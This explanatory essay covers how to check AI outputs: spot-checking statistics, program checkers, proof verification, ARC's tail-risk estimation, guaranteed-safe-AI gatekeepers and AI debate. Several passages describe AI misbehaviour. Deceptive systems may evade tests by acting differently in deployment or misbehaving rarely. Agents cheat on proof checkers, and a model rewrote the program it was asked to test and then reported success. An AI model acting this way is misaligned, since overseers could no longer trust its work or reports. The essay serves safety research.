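Later events show whether a forecast was right, but much of a scientist's other work, such as reading a paper correctly or choosing the right statistical test, can't be checked this way. Experts can look for mistakes in such work, but an AI can produce far more of it than they have time to read. The usual compromise is spot-checking, which means examining a sample of a system's outputs and inferring the quality of the rest.

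### Three divided by n

Suppose an AI gives wrong answers at a rate p, and an expert checks n of its answers at random. Each answer is right with probability 1 − p, so the chance that she finds no errors is

(1 − p)^n

A system with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 spot checks without an error. A system with a higher rate is even less likely to pass, so statisticians say that 3,000 clean checks give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. For n clean checks, the 95% confidence limit is about 3/n. This is because a system with error rate p passes all n checks with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−pn) is about 5% when pn is 3.

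This isn't quite the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which would also require a prior. A Bayesian who began by giving every possible error rate equal weight would be about 95% sure, but one who had good reason to expect frequent errors would be less sure. If a developer tests 20 systems that each make errors at a rate of 0.1%, at least one will probably get through 3,000 checks without a mistake by luck. And if the expert finds an error and the developers retrain the system to remove it, the count has to start again, because the earlier checks were of a different system.

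Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the limit on the error rate only from 3/n to about 6.9/n, where n is the number of clean checks. Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many checks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, experts would need about three million clean checks. At ten minutes each, that is 250 years of full-time work. A system exactly at this limit would still make about ten errors in ten million answers.

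### What the bound assumes

The calculation depends on four assumptions. The first is that the sample is random. Suppose 1% of the questions doctors ask an AI concern rare diseases, and the AI gets half of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 3,000 answers would contain about 15 errors. But if the testers write their own questions and think only of common diseases, they may find none.

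The expert must also recognise an error when she sees one. If she notices only a tenth of the errors she reads, the limit becomes 3/(0.1 × n), and 3,000 clean checks show only that the rate is below 1%. If she can't recognise some kind of error at all, she can't learn how common it is from any number of clean checks.

The third assumption is that the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. In AXRP's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, an AI researcher, describes two ways a deceptive system could get past tests. It could wait for a clear sign that it was in real use, which would break this assumption. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that testers would probably miss it. A system that did this once in 100,000 answers would have a 97% chance of passing 3,000 checks, and would then misbehave about 100 times in ten million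 answers. Someone who tampers with a system can also hide a fault that no practical amount of testing will find.

Testers can partly protect themselves by drawing the sample after the AI has finished the work. If an AI has already completed and stored 100,000 analyses, and the expert then picks 3,000 of them at random, the AI can't have treated those 3,000 differently. The bound then holds for that batch, even if the errors come in clusters, but it doesn't cover the next batch.

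Finally, an error rate counts every error equally, whether it is a misspelt name or a tenfold overdose. This is reasonable if the errors are similarly harmful, but if the worst possible mistake would cost a billion dollars, a 0.1% limit on the error rate allows an expected loss of up to a million dollars per answer.

### When a few checks are enough

For some problems, computer scientists have found checks that do much better than 3/n. These checks use exact mathematical relations between correct answers, which make errors hard to miss.

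In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers, which test a single answer from a program by asking it further questions, without assuming that any of its replies are correct. Suppose a program reports that two diagrams, each made of hundreds of identical dots joined by lines, are connected differently, so that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one diagram, shuffles its dots, and asks the program whether the result matches the first diagram. If the patterns differ, a correct program always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled diagram contains no clue about which one the checker chose, so the program has only a 50% chance of giving the answer that fits the coin. A false answer has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

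Twenty questions therefore give as much assurance about this answer as millions of random checks would give about an error rate. They also work against a program designed to deceive, because the program can't find out how the coin landed.

A year later Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a test for linear functions. In the simplest version, a function takes a string of bits and returns a single bit. It is linear if, for all inputs x and y,

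f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

where addition works on each bit separately and 1 + 1 = 0. The test picks x and y at random and checks this equation.

A small example is the function f of two bits that returns 1 for 11 and 0 for the other three inputs. There are 16 ways to choose x and y. Choosing 01 and 10 fails the test, because f(01) + f(10) is 0 but f(11) is 1. In all, six of the 16 choices fail, or 37.5%. The nearest linear function always returns 0, and it disagrees with f on one input in four, or 25%. A later, sharper version of the theorem shows that, for any function that returns one bit, the share of failed tests is at least the share of inputs on which the function differs from the nearest linear function.

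Suppose the inputs are 100 bits long, so a complete table of answers would have about 10^30 entries. If 300 random tests all pass, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of tests would fail. If so, the function agrees with some linear function on at least 99% of inputs. The tester looks up only 900 answers and doesn't need to know whether any of them is right.

She can then repair the remaining errors. To find the right value for an input x, she picks a random r and calculates f(x + r) + f(r). Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so each value is wrong at most 1% of the time, and the sum is right at least 98% of the time. If she repeats this 15 times and takes the majority answer, she will be wrong less than once in a billion times. This is true for every x, including one that an opponent picked because the program gets it wrong. Spot-checking alone only limits the average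 error rate, but the repair turns that limit into a guarantee for each answer. The test doesn't show that f is the linear function somebody wanted, but 100 repaired answers, one for each input bit, are enough to identify which linear function it is.

Sorting has useful structure too. In 1998 Funda Ergün, Kannan and colleagues described spot-checkers, which read only a small part of a program's output and accept it if it is nearly correct. The obvious check for a sorted list, comparing random pairs of neighbours, can miss serious disorder. If a list of 1,000 numbers runs from 501 to 1,000 and then from 1 to 500, only one pair of neighbours is out of order, although half the numbers would have to move to sort the list. Comparing numbers from random positions would expose that list quickly, but would usually miss the faults in a list that runs 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on.

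A better test picks a random entry and does a binary search for it, comparing it with the middle entry, keeping the half where it should be, and repeating. If the search doesn't end at the entry's position, the list is out of order. Any two entries that pass must be in the right order relative to each other, because both were compared with the same number at the point where their searches separated. The entries that pass therefore form a sorted list. With a million different numbers, 300 successful searches read about 6,000 entries and give 95% confidence that at least 99% of the list would be in order if the rest were removed. The tester still has to check separately that the program didn't lose or add any numbers.

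The most striking result of this kind is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992. A single false step can ruin an ordinary proof, and a reader who samples ten of its 1,000 steps has only a 1% chance of seeing that step. The theorem says that anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a reader can check by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the statement has no valid proof of the permitted length, any fake fails this check at least half the time, and 20 independent checks reduce the chance of being fooled to about one in a million. The rewriting spreads the effect of any mistake over the whole text, and the original construction used linearity tests to check that the text had the right form. The guarantee requires the writer to fix the whole text before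 the reader chooses which bits to read.

### Why scientific judgement is harder to sample

Each of these methods has an exact definition of a correct answer, and a proof that a seriously wrong output must often break some simple rule. Scientific judgement usually has neither. Suppose an AI reads 40 trials of a migraine tablet and concludes that the tablet probably helps adults but the evidence for teenagers is too weak. No equation connects this conclusion to what the AI should say about a different tablet. An expert checking the conclusion has to read the trials herself.

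Simple consistency checks still apply, such as whether the AI's probabilities add up to 100% and whether its answer stays the same when the question is rephrased. But a system can pass them all and be wrong. The linearity test is powerful because Blum and his colleagues proved that a function that nearly always passes it must be close to linear. Nobody has proved that a system that gives consistent answers about medicine must be close to the truth.

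One could try to rewrite scientific arguments as formal proofs, to which the PCP theorem would apply. This would help check the statistics and the computer code. But the premises would include statements such as "the patients in this trial resemble the patients who will take the tablet", and a formal proof doesn't establish its premises. Checking them would still take expert judgement, so an AI scientist's conclusions would need slow, fallible reviewers even if its calculations could be checked with very little computation.

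### Five ways past a reviewer

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines what happens when those reviewers have to judge AI agents' research on AI safety. Some developers plan to use today's agents to make the next generation safe, then use that generation to work on the one after, with people doing less of the research each time. At every stage, the research should produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage the research.

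A task is crisp if experts can reliably agree whether an answer is right, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when people's judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. A panel of them checking an AI's papers would have approved those that assumed the aether existed.

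The paper gives five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research. Three of them mainly undermine the assumption that the checker recognises errors.

- **Optimisation pressure.** Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers and reviewers can spot 90 of them. If training removes exactly those 90, the error rate falls to 0.1%, but reviewers now find nothing however many answers they check.
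- **Alien mistakes.** Agents may make errors that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. One example in the paper is an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it under a file name that tells the model under test what the test is for. That model might then behave differently, which would also break the assumption that behaviour is the same whether or not anyone is checking.
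- **Arguments that people can't evaluate.** A safety argument for a very capable AI might use concepts that no reviewer can follow. The share of errors that reviewers recognise could then be zero, and the bound would disappear.

The fourth reason is that AI research is more correlated, since the agents share training data and often the same weights. This undermines the assumption that errors do similar amounts of harm. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming, and then ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption and together provide no more evidence than one paper, it is still 33%. Checking the papers individually could show that each was right about its own experiment, but a developer who treated them as independent would still be far too confident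 that the agent is not scheming.

The fifth is volume. Agents can write many more papers than people can, so reviewers are under pressure to hurry and correlations are easier to miss. Developers might ask an agent to choose a few key papers for people to read, but that sample would no longer be random, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers would have to trust the agent's choice.

The paper argues persuasively about what could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often it does. It cites current models that cheat on impossible coding tasks and claim to have finished work they haven't, and it acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. One experiment it proposes would help measure this. A red team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team would try to find them with help from other agents. If reviewers found 60 of 100 planted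 errors, the limit after n clean checks would be 3/(0.6 × n). But this would hold only if real errors were as easy to find as the planted ones, and alien mistakes might be harder.

The conclusion also applies less strongly to most other sciences. Bowkis and colleagues note that physics corrected its mistake about the aether because later experiments contradicted it. A chemist who relies on a wrong AI paper will often find that her reaction doesn't work. Safety research can't depend on this kind of correction if a mistake is discovered only after a dangerous system is in use.

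They see two main ways forward. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope the skill carries over. The other is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones, as in a debate between two AIs, though they doubt existing methods can combine correlated pieces of evidence. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original findings from them. People could then read all the new studies instead of a sample.

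### Searching for failures

Testers can search for inputs that cause errors instead of waiting for errors to turn up at random, then train the system on what they find. Researchers call this adversarial training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried it in 2022 with a language model that continued short stories.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a model that read three sentences and wrote one more. The "catastrophe" was a sentence in which a character suffered a new injury. A second model, the classifier, blocked any sentence it judged to contain a new injury. It failed when it let through a sentence that did contain one. The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them, so the test came close to meeting the second assumption. Contractors wrote stories designed to fool the classifier, another language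 model paraphrased the successful ones, and the researchers trained the classifier on the results.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes the original aim as a system that never produced an injurious sentence, as far as anyone could tell. The project fell short, and Ziegler, who led it, told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing". Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool with the kinds of attack it had trained on, but brought no measurable improvement on ordinary stories. Models have improved enormously since then, so the experiment is poor evidence about what today's systems could achieve. But it illustrates that removing the failures people find does not necessarily make the remaining ones rarer in normal use.

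### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, hopes to avoid the 3/n limit. It wants to calculate from a network's weights how often the network will fail, instead of running it many times and counting failures.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that should never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm. A separate program, the catastrophe detector, returns 1 if a suggestion would cause such harm and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the probability of a 1 on a specified range of inputs, even if nobody has found an input that produces one.

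*Competing with sampling*, a later post from the center, shows how knowledge of a network's structure could help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^(−18). Testers would need about 10^18 random samples to observe a catastrophe directly, but only about three million to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. Like Bengio's argument about coordinated errors, this estimate depends almost entirely on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

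The center wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it hasn't formally defined. The main idea is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a simple analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network is then run on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and returns 1 each time. A spot-checker would estimate the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate it at 100/2^n and raise this only if it found a structural reason why the other outputs should also be 1. The approach might therefore work on a deceptive system, whose reasons for behaving well on tested inputs don't apply to other inputs.

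An early version of the method described the typical activity in each layer of a network by a bell curve and calculated the next layer's curve from it. The center also gives an example where this fails. In it, a network's first layer does a complicated yes-or-no calculation on the input, and its second layer repeats the calculation and returns 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the network always returns 1. But an estimator that works one layer at a time and can't track the calculation treats the two results as separate coin tosses, so it estimates a 50% chance that the network returns 1.

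### How well the estimates work

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two such methods on the probability that a small language model will rank a particular rare token first. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having searched. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extends it to rare cases. Both did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

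In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reached a less simple conclusion on the same benchmark, which uses models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton had got the true figures by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of text. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in that many inputs, so the figures for the rarest tokens are rough. Importance sampling often found no suitable input for the benchmark's tokens and gave an estimate of zero. This weakness didn't show in the earlier comparison because each method's estimates were adjusted using the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't have in practice.

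Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many examples of the model's internal activity, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If each round keeps one example in ten, nine rounds reach a probability of one in a billion. Under a scoring rule that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the others on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When the rule penalized underestimates much more heavily, an older extrapolation method scored best because it tends to overestimate. That bias may be an advantage in a safety test, but a developer who wants to know the actual risk would need the more accurate method. Neither gives a guarantee like the 3/n bound, and the new method badly underestimated some probabilities because its assumptions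 about the model's activity were wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's clearest success is with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was even larger for rare events. N random samples give almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N, but with a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. It often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't tried to make it run efficiently. The theorem in the underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*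 (2026), covers the average over random weights as networks become very wide, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network.

Training gives a network the kind of structure that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which the center expects to be much harder. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers says that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it. He adds that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". The plan also needs a mathematical description of the inputs that people will send, and a definition of good behaviour, on which the center has spent very little time.

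There are also theoretical obstacles. Accurate estimates are computationally infeasible for some networks, and most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The center hopes to get around this by watching the network during training, before its structure becomes hard to recognise. It also argues that rough estimates may be enough, because a deceptive system would sometimes misjudge whether it was being tested and so cause detectable harm more often than an honest one, even if both rates were too low to measure by sampling.

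If all this worked, it would remove the need for random samples and for good behaviour outside tests. It would also work with a much weaker detector. One that recognised a sophisticated deception only once in a trillion times could still be useful, because the estimator could measure that probability and training could reduce it. But the detector needs some chance of recognising the deception, and it mustn't raise false alarms more often than it recognises the deception. It also has to be a program. Developers may be able to write one that recognises fabricated data, but to recognise a plausible misreading of an experiment, they would first need the reliable judge of scientific reasoning they were trying to build.

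## Checking the answers instead of the reasoner

Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute without knowing who solved it or how. If an AI's scientific conclusions came with evidence as easy to check, people could rely on them without specifying what good reasoning is or measuring how often the AI goes wrong. The check would have to work even if the AI were careless or dishonest. It would also have to require much less ability than the AI has, because otherwise people would need a second AI just as capable and as hard to trust.

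### Proofs from a source that nobody trusts

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. A formal proof spells out every step in an exact language, and each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One rule lets us conclude "B" from "A" and "if A then B." A program can apply this rule by comparing symbols, regardless of what A and B mean.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the example of Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs. One checker for it is 350 lines of Python and checks about 40,000 theorems in a few seconds. Once people have made sure that those 350 lines are correct, they can accept any proof that passes, even from an AI they have good reason to distrust. Unlike a spot check, a successful proof check settles the theorem.

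Until recently, formal proofs took so much labour that few researchers wrote them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an AI-written proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, together with a version in Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

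*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates how long the second job would have taken people. Cook's figures amount to 40 hours per page of an undergraduate textbook and 20 times that per page of research, or 132,800 hours for a 166-page paper. The factor of 20 is a guess, and OpenAI may have used many computers during its 17 hours. But even if Cook's total is ten times too high, people would have needed about 13,000 hours, so the saving in human labour is still very large.

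### What the checker doesn't check

A proof checker can verify a proof, but people still have to decide whether the proved statement is the one they wanted. A passage quoted in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026) makes this point and adds that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean for new proofs to build on.

In 2026 some experienced users of proof assistants, the programs in which people write and check formal proofs, warned against treating them as a cure for unreliable AI. They had asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write tests for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. The model rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success. An AI could similarly prove something about a simpler program than the one people will use. A badly chosen definition or assumption can also make a theorem nearly useless, as when a proof assumes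 that a program always finishes but the program might run forever.

The checker itself can have weaknesses. The proof assistant ACL2 lets users mark code as trusted, and the critics used this feature to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. The developers of another proof assistant, Agda, had recorded 83 bugs that let someone prove a falsehood, nine of them still open. Anyone who can prove one falsehood can use it to prove any other statement. Such bugs rarely matter to a mathematician who wants the right answer, but an AI rewarded for passing the checker may learn to exploit them. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 conjectures in Lean, and that 14% cheated despite instructions not to.

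These weaknesses seem fixable. Readers of the critique replied that Lean's kernel, the small core that checks finished proofs, has no known holes, and that Lean now has a tool for checking proofs from hostile sources. Making sure that the right statement was proved is harder, because somebody has to read the statement and know what it should be.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs had Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors.

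The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised another 14, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an outdated citation. The company therefore withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, within days. Nobody had picked these 17 at random, so the share with faults could be much higher. A proof checker reliably catches sign errors, but only in arguments that somebody has translated into its language.

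In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. That count may date from the first days after the release, so it is weak evidence about progress since then. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings. The October release left much more of the checking to readers than OpenAI's earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which the company had helped to formalise the proofs and taken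 responsibility for their correctness.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. A Lean proof for every manuscript would have shown him which results were true, but he would still have had to find the seven relevant ones.

Readers can also misunderstand what a formal proof covers. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper on fluid motion with the accompanying Lean code. One estimate in the paper is stronger than its counterpart in the code, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different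 proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can read the final statement in Lean and ignore the paper, but a mathematician who wants to use the stronger estimate in her own work can't rely on the code to verify it.

The same article describes a case that outsiders can't check. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another famous problem, which concerns a theory in particle physics. The company left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it.

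Outside mathematics, proof checking works for the parts of science that consist of theorems or programs, such as a proof that a statistical procedure limits false discoveries. A formal proof cannot establish an empirical fact, such as bismuth's melting point of 271°C, from axioms alone.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, try to extend proof checking to the physical world. Their 17 authors include Bengio and Omohundro. They want AI systems to come with a guarantee built from three parts:

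- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally using levels of risk that society has chosen.
- A verifier shows, by a proof or a limit on probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

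Omohundro thinks it is impractical to prove much about a large neural network directly. He prefers a gatekeeper, a simple program that stands between the AI and the world. The AI can work out an action by any method, but it must also supply a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

The world model can be approximate. Nora Ammann, another coauthor, explains that it should be a sound overapproximation, which means it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't.

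Suppose an AI controls the heater of a laboratory incubator that is at 40°C and must stay below 50°C. Engineers don't know exactly how fast the incubator warms, but they are sure it never warms by more than 2 degrees a minute. If the AI proposes four minutes of heating, the model gives a maximum of 48°C, and the gatekeeper allows it. If the AI proposes six minutes, the maximum is 52°C, and the gatekeeper refuses, although the real temperature might only have reached 46°C. The gatekeeper blocks some harmless actions, but its guarantee holds however clever the AI is, as long as the heater is the only thing the AI controls and the figure of 2 degrees is right. An assumed maximum of 20 degrees a minute would be just as sound, but the gatekeeper would then block nearly everything.

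Ammann describes several extra defences. The gatekeeper could allow any action that a simple backup controller can still recover from, so it would need to check only a few steps ahead. A monitor could compare the incubator's real temperature with the model's predictions and switch to the backup if they don't match. If an AI might hide a message in its choice among several acceptable answers, people could demand a proof that only one answer is acceptable. The AI could then only give that answer or decline.

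### Must the model be as capable as the AI?

Andrew Dickson, in a critique of formal verification for AI safety, replies that engineers have never had proofs of this kind about physical outcomes. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers proved that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

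Biology looks much harder. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson adds that even a perfect proof about a machine wouldn't show that the machine we actually have is the one the proof describes.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order would have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, and he thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

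Omohundro answers that he never proposed this. In his proposal, a board of biologists would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Ammann more ambitiously suggests comparing each protein that a virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling only the tiny patch of membrane where they meet. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This test would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is beyond current science. It also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, which would need a separate model.

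Ryan Greenblatt, who had questioned the Bayesian part of Bengio's plan, asks how much knowledge the world model would need. An AI might write code containing a flaw that no person has discovered. A world model that can't distinguish flawed code from safe code must either let both through or block both, and being cautious doesn't help. A model that can distinguish them probably needs to be nearly as intelligent as the AI.

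Joar Skalse replies that the model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification. Cryptographers can prove that a code is secure under stated assumptions without a theory of the people who will use it, and engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake without modelling the climate. Greenblatt answers that ordinary tools already handle these cases, so the proposal has to prove useful in cases they can't handle. Skalse suggests a detailed model of the human body that could be used to check whether a new drug is harmful. Because such a model would leave out most other subjects, it might be much less capable overall than the AI that designs the drug.

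The answer seems to depend on whether all possible harm must pass through something that people can describe. The incubator's temperature can rise only through the heater, so a model with one number can restrain an AI of any ability. Another participant in the debate, who supports formal verification, says it is feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but far harder to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug on somebody else's server, because the proof would have to cover software that the author has never seen. It is harder still to rule out harm that passes through human minds.

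Ammann accepts much of this. She recommends the method for well-understood subjects, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters describe narrow uses when they argue that the method is feasible, but very powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. The complaint is fair, although the narrow uses would still be valuable. He also says that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong.

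The method can check an AI scientist's claims when they follow from accepted theory, such as a claim that a new reactor design will stay below a certain temperature, but it can't check a discovery that changes the theory. A nineteenth-century verifier with Newton's laws as its world model could have confirmed the calculations behind the nonexistent planet Vulcan, but it would have rejected general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit.

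### Questions that a liar can't prepare for

A written proof contains everything the checker will see. In an interactive proof, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, the checker can ask the prover random questions. This lets a checker with little computing power confirm some calculations that are far too long for it to repeat.

Suppose an AI has to add up the formula

g(x, y) = x + y + xy

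over every choice of 0 or 1 for x and y. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the right total is 5. The AI claims that it is 7. The checker first asks for the sum over y alone, with x left as a variable. The honest reply is 3x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 4 when x is 1, for a total of 5. To support its claim, the AI has to send a false formula, such as 5x + 1, which gives 1 and 6.

The checker now picks a random value for x, which doesn't have to be 0 or 1. If the value is 10, the AI's formula gives 51. The checker calculates g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 10 + 21 = 31, so the AI's formula is wrong. The graphs of two different formulas of this kind are straight lines that cross at most once. If the checker chooses among a million values, a wrong formula therefore has at most a one in a million chance of passing the check.

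Two variables hardly need this treatment, but each round of questions removes one variable, however many there are. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10^30 terms, and the checker needs only 100 rounds and a single calculation of the formula at the end. (In practice, the arithmetic starts again from zero at a large prime number, which keeps the numbers manageable.)

Carsten Lund and three colleagues developed this method around 1990. Adi Shamir soon used it to show that an interactive proof exists for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. The theorem limits the checker's work, but the prover may need far more computing power than any real machine has. Later versions for narrower kinds of calculation also keep the prover's work feasible. They suit scientific claims such as "this program, run on these data, gives this result".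 A climate scientist could use one to confirm that a supercomputer ran a simulation correctly, but not that the simulation resembles the climate.

### Training a model to prove its answers

An AI has to learn to take part in such a proof. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed self-proving models. On most questions, such a model gives the right answer and proves it to a fixed verifier. The verifier is an ordinary program that almost never accepts a wrong answer to any question, whichever model produces it.

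They tried this on greatest common divisors. Suppose a model says that the largest number dividing both 84 and 30 is 6. To prove it, the model supplies two more numbers, −1 and 3. The verifier confirms that 6 divides 84 and 30, and that

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, no pair of whole numbers would have given 3, because every whole-number combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. If it had answered 12, the verifier would have found that 12 doesn't divide 30.

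Amit and her colleagues trained a small language model on examples of successful proofs. It gave the right answer about 99% of the time, but could prove it only about 60% of the time. When the examples also included intermediate steps of the calculation, it could prove its answer about 96% of the time. In a second method, the model produces its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts.

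A user who rejects every unproved answer loses some correct ones but almost never accepts a wrong one. Unlike the 3/n limit from spot checks, this protection covers unusual questions as well as common ones. But somebody first has to write the verifier, and nobody knows how to do that for a claim like "this tablet prevents migraine". It is possible for many problems in algebra and for some in optimisation, where a short calculation can confirm that no better solution exists.

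### Two AIs and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to check answers that have no exact verifier. Two AIs argue for different answers in ordinary language, a person decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose an AI claims that 40 trials together show that the migraine tablet helps teenagers. Its opponent replies that trial 17, one of the largest, included almost no teenagers, and points to the table of participants' ages. The judge needs to read only that table. If every claim in an argument rests on ten others, and this continues for ten levels, the argument contains ten billion basic claims. A debate follows a single path through the argument, so the judge has to check only one of them.

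Irving and his colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle the same very large class of problems that interactive proofs cover. They also ran a simple experiment in which the judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two debaters arguing for different digits took turns revealing them.

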